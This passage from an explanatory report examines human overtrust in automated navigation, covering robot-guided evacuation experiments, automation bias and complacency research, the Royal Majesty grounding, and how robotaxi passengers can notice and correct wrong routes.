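The participants' comments are the best evidence that being in an experiment affected their choices. Of the 42 people who chose a bad robot again in the bonus maze, 15 said they did so out of curiosity, as did 13 of the 30 or so in the emergency maze. Hardly anyone would follow an unreliable guide out of curiosity in a real fire. Other participants thought the robot was still better than searching alone, or that it would improve.

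In the building with real smoke, everyone in the main experiment followed a robot that had got lost, while about half of those in the virtual emergency stopped using it. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a feeling of actual danger increases overtrust. The timing of the choice seems at least as important. In the maze, people chose on a screen before the clock started, while in the building they chose with an alarm sounding and smoke in front of them. Urgency may make people more cautious when they can decide in advance and more compliant when they have to decide on the spot, but neither experiment compared these two situations.

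### Later experiments

People also followed robots in later evacuation tests. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during what their 112 participants thought was a different experiment. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed, some alone and some in groups. This is a strong effect, because people tend to prefer leaving a building the way they came in. However, the result doesn't show whether people would follow a robot they had just seen fail.

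Robots had less influence in other studies. Wagner describes an evacuation test by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot influenced only about 12% of the evacuees. In the simulations that *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. A robot's authority may therefore depend on who else is there. Like someone riding alone in a robotaxi, the lone volunteer in the smoke had nobody to copy.

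In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot in a family home contradicted what a person remembered, and participants tended to side with the robot. Many were inclined to follow its recommendation even if they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. This held whether the robot's communication was high or low in transparency, which suggests that more explanation does not reliably stop people from following a faulty robot. The task was not navigation, so the study offers only general support for the smoke experiment's findings.

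*If I Can See You* (2026) reports interviews about AI companions with virtual bodies that appear in the user's surroundings. One interviewee said that if such a guide pointed the wrong way, "I might follow without questioning it." Another expected to trust an AI partner more if it appeared at human size. People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, so interviews can't replace watching whether someone walks toward the wrong exit. Still, these users could describe the danger and expected to follow the guide anyway.

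### Missing an error and going along with it

People who keep following a wrong route may have missed the error or noticed it and complied, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. In the virtual mazes, participants' comments suggest that most followers had noticed the robot's failure. Of the 42 people who went back to a bad robot in the bonus maze, only 6 commented that they had not realised it performed badly, as did 2 of about 30 in the emergency maze.

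The count is misleading, though, because the experiments included only the two failures that people could recognise quickly. Robinette and colleagues tried others in pilot studies and dropped them. When a robot circled an obstacle, participants needed several laps to realise that anything was wrong. When it went round a large part of the maze, they needed at least one full loop, possibly several minutes. Another robot searched everywhere except where the exit was and then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When a robot got stuck against a wall, participants did not understand that it was stuck.

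When a robot searches the whole building, each leg of its route makes sense, as in the endless detour between two blocked doors. People seem to be poor at noticing this kind of error, but fairly good at noticing when a robot stops in a corner. The share of followers who miss an error therefore depends mostly on what the error looks like, so no single percentage will apply to wrong routes in general.

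People may also go along with an error because they often hear navigation messages that are wrong for harmless reasons and assume the next one is harmless too. Schaub and colleagues mounted five navigation devices in one car and recorded their messages on real drives. They counted a message as false if it contradicted the driver's intended route, and 43% were false. This is not an error rate, because the drives included deliberate detours for coffee or sightseeing. Drivers could expect nearly all the false messages, such as repeated instructions to return to the original route. Only 2% of all messages were both false and unexpected, like a command to turn around on a motorway.

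Failing to notice a wrong route and failing to question it need different remedies. A clearer display might help a passenger who has not noticed that the car is heading for the wrong hospital, but it would do little for one who has noticed and trusts the system over their own judgment. The second passenger shows automation bias, which means accepting an automated recommendation instead of checking it, even against contrary evidence.

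### From following to sitting still

Everyone in these experiments had to do something to follow a wrong route. The Seattle drivers had to pick each stretch of road on a touchscreen and press a button to confirm it, so they had seven chances to reconsider on every trip. The volunteers in the smoke had to walk the route themselves. A robotaxi passenger typically chooses only the destination and doesn't have to do anything after that, so they may never get an instruction they could question.

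A more useful question is therefore whether passengers will keep checking a machine that has always worked. Ullrich and colleagues studied this by asking 110 participants to imagine being on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they could either go on an exciting trip or make a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help. The robot fed the cat reliably for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and the cat died if the participant had not checked. While the robot was working reliably, participants' trust rose quickly and they checked less. Demonstrations of the robot's skills and reports from other users had little lasting effect.

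A passenger's position is similar in that checking takes a little effort every time and almost never finds anything wrong, although no real cat was at risk and a passenger can look out of the window without giving up a safari. Checking less than the machine's reliability warrants is called automation complacency, which researchers have studied mainly in people whose job is to monitor automated systems. A regular robotaxi user may have had hundreds of correct rides before the first wrong one.

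Passengers have some advantages over evacuees. Most wrong routes involve no alarm or smoke, so a passenger may have minutes to think rather than seconds. Robinette and colleagues point out that an evacuee can't change what the robot does and can only choose between its directions and their own judgement. They contrast this with operators in other studies, who could take over from a robot and typically stopped using its autonomous mode when it performed badly. A passenger is between the two, unable to steer but perhaps able to ask for a stop.

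Hesitating is worse in a car than on foot, however, because the car keeps following the wrong route while the passenger hesitates. In the follow-up conditions of the smoke experiment, 5 of 16 people did not go where the robot pointed, but 2 of those 5 just stood and waited. If all 16 had reacted the same way in a car, only 3 would have done anything to change its course.

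## Do people who are assigned to monitor navigation catch its errors?

Unlike passengers, ships' officers, dispatchers and drivers of partly automated cars have a duty to check the route, and they usually have some training and a way to take control. They catch some errors that a passenger would miss but overlook others that seem obvious afterwards. Researchers have studied why for decades.

### Why monitoring gets worse

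The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a job partly because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks are hard for someone who no longer does the job.

Staying alert while monitoring navigation is difficult. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A ship's officer may be on watch for four hours. A more reliable route planner makes the work duller, because the person waits longer for an error.

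An alert person may also be attending to something else. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The automated task is the easiest to neglect because it continues without their input. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation lists workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

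Automation bias differs from complacency in that the person already has the evidence in front of them. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates the two by whether the first failure after a long run of correct operation is wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, or missing advice, which exposes complacency. A dispatcher in the six-junction town who approves a route through B–C with a notice of its closure on the desk shows automation bias. If the notice was instead in a folder that the dispatcher had stopped opening because the software usually warned of closures, the error is complacency.

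Monitors also lose situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who navigate by hand gain this understanding because they need it for their next decision, but monitors can do without it until something fails. Their skills fade too, and Bainbridge pointed out that they will need those skills most in an abnormal situation, when the machine has just failed.

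Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing an error doesn't prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking at something else when an error occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that the person checked less often than the ideal monitor would.

If checking a route takes 30 seconds and 1 route in 1,000 is wrong, a supervisor must spend an average of 500 minutes checking to find each error. That isn't worth the time if the typical error wastes ten minutes, but it is well worth it if the error puts a ship on a sandbank. The right amount of checking therefore depends heavily on the rare, serious errors, and a supervisor who has seen only minor ones will probably check too little.

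### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The following evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

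The cable between the GPS receiver and its antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating its position from the last known one using only speed and compass heading. It chirped for one second and showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark, so the autopilot continued to steer by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

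The receiver's estimates did not account for wind or current, and wind and sea were pushing the ship west-southwest. The planned route was correct throughout, so this was a localisation error. The error grew by only about half a nautical mile an hour, too slowly for anyone on board to feel.

The crew failed to detect it for more than 34 hours, according to NTSB, although they had several ways of checking the ship's position.

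| Check | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The same GPS receiver | The ship appeared to be on its route |
| Map on the radar screen | The same GPS receiver | The ship appeared to be within 200 metres of its route |
| Alarm comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate | The same compass and speed readings for both | The two agreed, so the alarm never sounded |
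| Finding the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | Radar, with GPS to predict where the buoy would be | The chief officer took a different buoy for it |
| Depth alarm | Depth sounder, independent of GPS | The setting was 0 metres instead of the usual 3, so the alarm could not warn anyone |
| Comparison with Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land | Independent of GPS | Loran-C was working, but the officers did not compare the two systematically |

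The first three checks could not have revealed the error, because they used the receiver's estimates or the readings behind them. The fourth might have revealed it. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target at the time and place where he expected the entrance buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, and he didn't check further because the displays agreed. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes.

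The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe, because a steady drift would have put the ship about 14 miles off course by 5 p.m. NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy. When the captain asked, he said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water directly ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. His radar was set to a range of 6 miles, and at 12 miles it would have shown Nantucket. Someone on a nearby fishing boat radioed that the ship was somewhere large cruise ships rarely went, but the call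 did not sound urgent and had no effect.

At about 10.20 p.m. the ship swerved unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, set a second radar to a 12-mile range and saw the island less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded at 10.25 before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The lookouts had noticed signs of the error. The second officer could have acted but did not recognise it. The captain recognised it and acted within minutes, but too late. He had asked about the entrance buoy three times, but the answers were based on the same faulty position as the map on his screen.

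Inexperience doesn't explain this well. The captain had been at sea for 32 years, and the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on watch on this ship. The NTSB thought the officers may have stopped using a second source because GPS had worked so well for three and a half years. When GPS had failed before, the radar map had usually jumped about and an alarm had sounded, so they took a steady map and no alarm as proof that GPS was working. In the investigators' words, they were "sailing the map display". The autopilot's manual had warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it.

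It may have been sensible for the officers not to watch a small screen constantly, but not comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions is harder to justify. They went to the chart room every hour to plot the GPS position, and the Loran-C receiver was there too. A comparison would have taken very little time, and an error could have been disastrous as they approached a notoriously dangerous coast.

The case shows how several trained people can miss the same error, but not how often this happens, because accident reports don't cover crews that spot a loose cable within the hour.

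### Checking a route that a computer proposes

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots had to reroute four simulated flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and time. Ten others could also ask it for a route within limits they chose for turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start.

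On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the route chose it, compared with three in the group that could ask for suggestions and one in the group that could only sketch routes. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the first and last groups about 30% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

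The computer's influence was much clearer on a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only 2 of the 10 who sketched their own routes chose it, and most of the other 8 stayed farther from the storm. All these routes were acceptable, so the difference shows that suggestions change what people choose, but not that they make people choose badly.

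Nine of the ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion for San Antonio still worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several looked at a better route to the west, rejected it because of turbulence on the last part, and then fell back on the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues think sketching helped because pilots had to choose one leg at a time and zoom in on the edge of the storm. That made it natural to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, which a finished route on a national map did not prompt them to do.

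Pilots who sketched their own routes also made poor choices. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who worked without suggestions chose a route into headwinds that used about 3% more fuel, and three of the group had not looked at the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than necessary. People seem to be better than this software at allowing for errors in a forecast, but worse at searching through hundreds of possible routes.

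Explaining a suggested route change can help supervisors catch errors, up to a point. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated military convoy while looking out for threats and answering messages. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to each participant. Of these, 6 were wrong, and messages from a commander contained the information needed to reject those 6. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a reason, and a third got the reason and the age of the information behind it.

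| Explanation | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

Giving a reason cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 54% to 19%, and they rejected hardly any more of the good ones. The group that checked best also trusted the software least, although the difference in trust was significant only in comparison with the third group. A designer who chose between the explanations by how much people trusted the software would therefore have chosen the wrong version.

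Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, which makes sense because a participant who learns that a report is six hours old still has to decide whether that is too old. Leaving out the age would be a poor solution for road closures, where the problem is often that the report is old. Explaining what the age implies would probably be better, for example by saying that nobody has confirmed the road is open since last night's work began.

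In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference. The reasons may have helped mainly by making up for missing information. In both experiments, participants had more cause for suspicion than most real supervisors, because a third of the suggestions were wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, had relied on a system that had worked for years.

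People can distrust bad advice and still fail to fully correct it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022), 247 people recruited online checked plans for sending delivery trucks to different regions. Each person saw one plan from each of four simulated programs, which earned 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the best possible score, and could change each plan before submitting it. Participants trusted the 40% program less than the perfect one, but their final plans were significantly worse with any of the imperfect programs than with the perfect one.

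Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the plan they were given, meaning they started from it and changed too little. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Someone with a perfect plan could get full marks by changing nothing, while someone with a flawed plan had to find and repair every fault. Nobody planned the deliveries without advice, so there is no way to tell whether the bad plans made people do worse than they would have alone. The effect was also small. Advice quality accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in scores in the first two rounds and had no significant effect in the last two.

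Participants who described themselves as familiar with route planning trusted the programs more and scored lower. They were online workers rating themselves, not professional dispatchers, so the finding is weak evidence about real expertise. It is still a reason not to choose supervisors by asking them how well they read maps.

### Drivers as monitors

The pilots and dispatchers in these experiments had to choose or approve a route in advance. Drivers of partly automated cars usually have to notice a wrong turn while the car is making it, when they are also supposed to be watching traffic.

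Some do notice errors. Tesla users described wrong routes to Nordhoff and De Winter, who think the cause may have been a mismatch between the map and the navigation data. They list wrong routes among the reasons drivers disengaged the software, but not among the reasons the software disengaged itself, so in these accounts the driver caught the error. The interviews can't show how many errors drivers missed, since people don't report a wrong turn they never noticed.

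Some drivers also took over on unfamiliar roads because they did not trust the software there. This is a sensible precaution against bad driving. Steering by hand also makes them read the signs, which helps because drivers in a strange town would struggle to recognise a wrong turn.

Tesla's Autopilot software also monitored drivers and could switch itself off if steering-wheel sensors suggested that they were not paying attention. Earlier research that Nordhoff and De Winter cite found that some users manipulated the wheel to fake attention, and some slept. Even when a driver's hands are on the wheel, the sensors provide almost no evidence of whether anyone is checking the route.

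A second person in the car could help. RAC Foundation's *A passenger could improve safety for drivers in semi-autonomous cars* (2024) describes a University of Nottingham simulator study of 17 drivers, each with a front-seat passenger. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, so drivers could do other things on the motorway. Passengers helped with directions, reminded drivers to look at the road and stopped them from napping. But the pairs also watched films and played online chess against each other, and more than once a pair was so absorbed that it missed its exit.

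At Level 3, these drivers had no duty to monitor the driving, but somebody still had to watch for the exit. The same game distracted both people who could have done it, so they were not independent checks on each other, just as the chart and the radar map on the Royal Majesty were not.

Even drivers who noticed the exit in time would have had to take over the car, and all the participants controlled it poorly in the first ten seconds after doing so. They braked and accelerated erratically and wavered somewhat in the lane. The researchers suspect that some of this was drivers showing their passengers that they were in charge. A driver who spots the right exit at the last moment may therefore do better to miss it and let the navigation find another route.

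### What improves checking

People are likely to check a route better if they form a rough plan before they see the computer's. The pilots who sketched their own routes thought harder about the weather, but none of them sketched a route first and then compared it with a suggestion, so this exact procedure is untested. A dispatcher in the six-junction town could quickly write down "B–C closed, go through D" before opening the planner. The software would still do the searching, and a route through B would immediately look wrong to the dispatcher.

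Layton and colleagues propose a variation in which the computer shows the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that people may then fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one, or fail to see that all of them are bad.

Another improvement is to compare positions from sources that don't share a fault. The NTSB recommended that ships' navigation systems automatically compare several independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. A computer can do this every second, whereas a person may get bored. The NTSB also wanted alarms to continue until someone silences them, because the crew can easily miss a one-second chirp in another room. In a car, street signs provide an independent check that a second phone with the same outdated map would not.

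Monitors also need practice with failures. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had learned the navigation system by reading manuals and working alongside colleagues for three weeks, almost certainly without seeing it fail. The NTSB recommended formal training, repeated at intervals. People also monitor a machine better if they take over and do the job by hand from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this established finding in a computer model of human monitoring. An officer could, for instance, navigate by landmarks and Loran-C for part of each watch.

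Employers could also plant errors among the routes that supervisors check, provided no planted route ever reaches a vehicle. A supervisor who reviews 200 routes a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is wrong, will meet a real error about once a week. Planting four errors a day would give the supervisor more to find and provide 100 tests in 25 working days. If the supervisor caught 70 of them, the employer could estimate the detection rate for errors of that kind at 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. The planted errors would have to be as plausible as real ones, because catching an obvious error, such as a route through a lake, would reveal little about how well the supervisor detects real ones.

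## What can a passenger do about a wrong route in a driverless car?

A robotaxi passenger may be able to change the destination, ask the car to pull over, call an employee or, as a last resort, open the door. But Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox don't describe any way for riders to choose which roads the car takes. A dispatcher who rejects a route, by contrast, can draw another.

### What the controls do

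Waymo's app shows the planned route as a blue line on the map, which riders can check before they book, according to Waymo's *Freeway routes*. The line may change during the trip, because the car reroutes if it misses a turn or needs to avoid a busy junction. Waymo also warns that the best route for its cars may differ from the one a human driver would take, so an unusual route is weak evidence of a mistake. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, has a touchscreen that shows the trip's progress and estimated arrival time, according to the *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026).

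The main ways to intervene come from that guide, Waymo's *In-car features* and Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025).

| | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the destination | In the app | In the app | No method in the manual |
| Ask the car to pull over | App or screen | App, screen or overhead STOP button | Screen, but an employee confirms the request first |
| Call support | App or screen | App, screen or phone | App, screen, phone or overhead button |
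| Choose the route | No | No | No |

None of the companies promises how quickly its car will stop. Waymo's car looks for a safe spot, Tesla's stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can (which may take longer on a highway), and Zoox's pulls over at the earliest safe opportunity after the employee confirms. Zoox also warns that the call may take a moment to connect.

Some of the controls are hard to find or use. Waymo puts the pull-over option on its in-car screen under the cabin preferences, where a frightened passenger might not think to look. Riders in its newest model, the Ojai, can also ask Google's AI assistant Gemini to pull over. But according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026), Gemini can't control the route or access real-time driving data, so it presumably can't explain an unexpected turn either. A Zoox rider complained on AppleVis,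 a website for blind users of Apple products, that a sighted person had set the destination and that the app gave blind riders no way to see or change it.

Changing the destination is the closest a passenger comes to steering. A Waymo spokesperson told Jalopnik for *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* that riders can change the destination or add a stop at any time, and the car will change course. A passenger could also use an extra stop to crudely choose the route. In the six-junction town, a passenger who knows that B–C is closed could add a stop at D, and the car would then continue through E. Waymo doesn't suggest this use, though, and it only helps someone who already knows about the closure.

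The door controls are meant for emergencies. Pulling a Cybercab's door lever all the way up during a ride ends the trip and stops the car in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. A light pull does nothing while the car is moving. Zoox's emergency door handles are for riders who can't reach an employee or whom an employee has told to get out at once. Most Waymo cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but a rider who touches them can permanently lose access to the service, according to Waymo's *Announcements*.

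### Riders who tried to correct a route

*A reporter's trip in a driverless car named Peaches was a delight* (Liedtke, 2023) describes a ride across San Francisco in a Cruise car in September 2022. Near the reporter's hotel, the car told him to gather his belongings and seemed to be pulling over. Then it sped up and drove off in the opposite direction, and the screen showed that his destination was 20 minutes away. He called support, where an employee apologised and assured him that the car would now take him to the right place. It headed back, then drove away again. During his second call, staff told him that the car seemed to be malfunctioning, and it stopped in the middle of the street. He walked the last few blocks.

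Cruise's chief executive later apologised and said the company had fixed the problem. Liedtke mentions no official finding about the ride. Of the four steps (noticing the deviation, recognising it as an error, having a means to act, and acting in time), Liedtke completed the first two almost at once, but the third failed because the employee's correction did not last.

A similar call worked in July 2025. ABC7 News' *Waymo detour leaves SF tourist temporarily stuck inside garage with other robotaxis* (2025) describes a visitor whose car took him into a multi-storey car park full of empty Waymo cars on his way to a San Francisco convention. He eventually reached an employee, who overrode the car and put it back on the correct route. The visitor said that staff couldn't work out why the car had gone there. Waymo told the station that the car had calculated that the garage was on the quickest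 route. All four steps succeeded, partly because the mistake was obvious and waiting did no harm.

In February 2026 an Austin rider, Tyler Crawford, filmed himself telling Waymo's support line that his car was on the wrong side of the road. Samuels reports in *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic* that Crawford wrote that the car had turned into an active construction zone and then driven toward oncoming traffic. The first employee tried to transfer him to a colleague, but the connection was poor, and he said he would get out. He said he waited more than five minutes for somebody who could help. Samuels asked Waymo for comment but reports no explanation from the company for this ride and no official finding. Crawford noticed the error, recognised it and reached a person, but the fourth step, acting in time, failed.

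Tesla riders have had trouble with cars that drive in circles. One car tried to drop a passenger 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026). Support staff took several minutes to redirect it, and one asked the passenger whether he could change the destination on the screen himself. Another Tesla looped around a car park while an employee in the front passenger seat did nothing. InsideEVs reports that the customer called support after the car started its sixth loop, and the car completed another before a second agent stopped it. This fits the maze experiments, in which people needed several laps to realise that a robot was making no progress. At least at first, the delay in the car park was probably in recognising the problem.

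Elliot Slade and his fiancé were on Highway 101 near San Francisco in May 2026 when their Waymo reached a construction zone. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade said the car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and an officer shouted "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

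Waymo said it had identified improvements to make in construction zones and had restricted freeway access in the meantime. It also recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars over incidents of this kind, and records showed seven cases on Bay Area roads in a single day. The recall notice is the closest thing to an official finding in any of these cases, but it concerns a fleet-wide defect and doesn't establish what happened on Slade's ride. Slade saw the signs, lights and cones, so the failure came after he had noticed the problem. The news report doesn't mention any attempt to stop the car from inside, and there may not have been time.

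Waymo began to restore freeway rides on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), but its cars had more closed-lane incidents that autumn. The safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that when a company says it has fixed a problem, the public mostly has only its word.

The evidence on the Santa Monica ride of August 2026 is thinner. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes a Waymo that took a wrong route its passengers could not override, so they got out in the street. The summary includes neither Waymo's account nor an official finding. If it is right, the third step failed because the passengers had no working way to change the route.

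We can't estimate from these stories how often passengers fail to correct a route. Crawford's video had more than 1.6 million views because it was alarming, while someone who corrects the destination and arrives five minutes late has little reason to post about it. Even with seven incidents in a day, we can't calculate a rate without knowing the number of trips. We would need a company to publish how many riders objected to a route, how many were right, and how many of those got it changed in time.

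### How far the car gets in the meantime

At 30 mph a car covers half a mile in a minute, and at 65 mph nearly 1.1 miles. Reaching an agent could plausibly take a minute. Suppose the rider also needs 20 seconds to decide to seek help and 30 seconds to explain the problem, and the car then needs 30 seconds to find a place to stop.

| What the rider does | Time until the car stops | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
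|---|---|---|---|
| Decides and presses the pull-over button | 50 seconds | 0.4 miles | 0.9 miles |
| Decides, calls support and explains | 140 seconds | 1.2 miles | 2.5 miles |

A call as slow as Crawford's would use up five minutes before anyone could help, which is 2.5 miles at 30 mph and 5.4 miles at 65 mph. (A car in a city will usually cover less, because it spends part of the time at traffic lights.)

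These distances hardly matter if the car is heading for the wrong hotel, since driving 1.2 miles the wrong way and back takes less than five minutes, but they matter a great deal if there is a barrier ahead. In the six-junction town, a passenger who objects as the car leaves A has four minutes before it reaches B, which is enough time to call support. A passenger who waits until the barrier comes into view has about seven seconds, which is not enough even with the button.

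A passenger's best chance to correct a wrong route comes early in the trip, when there is the least evidence that anything is wrong. Waiting for proof is reasonable when the worst outcome is a late arrival, but not when someone has good reason to think the road ahead is closed.

### When stopping is worse than carrying on

Stopping a car because it is on the wrong route may endanger its passengers more than staying on the route would. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause accidents and deaths. If a car stops in a freeway lane, a driver approaching at 65 mph who first sees it from 100 metres away has about three and a half seconds to react. Stopping on the hard shoulder is better but still unpleasant. Electrek describes posts by a Tesla rider in Dallas whose car missed its exit. He filmed it trying to stop beside traffic that he estimated was moving at 80 to 90 mph.

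Getting out adds to the risk, because a person on foot has no seat belt, airbag or bodywork for protection. Zoox tells riders to stay in their seats after an unexpected stop unless they receive instructions to leave, and its doors open only on the kerb side when it drops people off on a road. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* gives similar advice. Strangers have also threatened and harassed some robotaxi passengers, and in that situation a moving car is safer than a parked one.

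If a wrong route only wastes time, changing the destination is usually better than stopping. On a freeway, the rider could enter an address just beyond the next exit, so that the car exits normally and stops on a quieter street. No company recommends this, and the new route would depend on the same map that may have caused the problem.

It would also have been too slow for Slade. Once a car is driving through a construction zone, stopping may well be the safest choice, because traffic is on the other side of the cones and there may be workers ahead. But a passenger can't easily judge that from the back seat, and Slade's car had already failed to respond properly to the cones.

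### What riders ask for

Two recent studies of real robotaxi rides, both from China, suggest that riders want more choice and more explanation. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used a robotaxi in the previous six months, and took 22 rides themselves with three companies. Several interviewees said they could not choose between routes; as one put it, "There's only one route." Another missed being able to stop for a bottle of water or to pick up a friend. But some praised the route information they had, because they could follow the car on the screen and trusted it not to take a detour to raise the fare.

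Deng and He also found that riders may not know how to act in an emergency. On one ride, the first author panicked when the car slowed to an abnormal speed. She saw no emergency button, and it took her a while to find a phone icon on the screen. Customer service then had a remote driver stop the car, but nobody explained what had happened. The researchers later found an SOS button in the cars of one company, Pony.ai, inconspicuously placed above the front passenger seat. They also found contradictory door instructions: press a button, according to a safety video, or pull the handle twice, according to a sign on the door. The 20 seconds for deciding in the table may be optimistic, since even a researcher who studies robotaxis struggled to find the controls.

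In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 first-time riders on a 15-kilometre Pony.ai trip through Guangzhou. The riders thought aloud for about 40 minutes and rated their trust in the car every two minutes. Trust rose over the ride for 11 riders, fell for one, stayed constant for two and fluctuated for 16. It fell mainly when the car did something unexpected, such as a lane change that one participant found "very incomprehensible". The car's screen showed what the car had detected and its planned trajectory. More than half of the 36 comments about the screen were negative, with complaints about missing traffic information and slow updates. One rider began watching it again when the traffic became complicated, which is weak evidence that a display can draw attention back to the driving when it matters.

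Neither study included a deliberately wrong route, so they show what riders want but not what would help them catch an error. Both samples were also young, with interviewees aged 19 to 29 in Deng and He's study and riders aged 18 to 36 in Guangzhou. Most passengers probably pay less attention than the Guangzhou riders, who could not use their phones and had two experimenters in the car.

Explanations could even make matters worse. Deng and He cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which detailed text explanations helped passengers keep feeling safe during incidents. That helps if the car is right, but a passenger on a wrong route ought to feel uneasy. In the six-junction town, the car could truthfully explain that it had chosen B–C as the fastest road on its map. A more useful message would include the alternative route and when someone last confirmed that B–C was open.

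### How much control to give

The case for letting riders choose a route is fairly strong. Liedtke knew San Francisco well enough to walk to his destination, but he couldn't give the car directions. An app could offer two or three routes that the software already considers drivable, and the car would still handle the driving. In the six-junction town, a local who had heard about the closure would choose the 13-minute route over the one listed as 10 minutes. If the road was actually open, the trip would take three minutes longer than necessary. But the benefit would be limited, because a visitor would choose the route with the shorter listed time.

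Control over stopping is different, because mistakes can hurt people. In the earlier example, about 24 of every 25 objections to a route would be mistaken, so a button that stopped the car at once would mostly stop cars that were going the right way. Some passengers would press it by accident. Evinced reports that a blind passenger set off a Zoox emergency call just by reading the Braille on the button. Others would press it as a prank or out of impatience. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* warns that riders who misuse the German operator's emergency stop button may lose their place in its test programme.

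Children and drunk passengers strengthen the case for limits. Tesla bars under-13s from the Cybercab, while Waymo lets 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone in some cities with a parent's permission. A teenager can probably use a pull-over button as well as an adult can, but may be less able to judge whether it is safe to get out. Drunk passengers are a bigger problem. They are among the people most likely to take a taxi, and one who mistakes the correct route for a wrong one could end up on the hard shoulder at night. But a drunk passenger who feels ill has a good reason to ask for a stop, so removing the button would be a poor solution.

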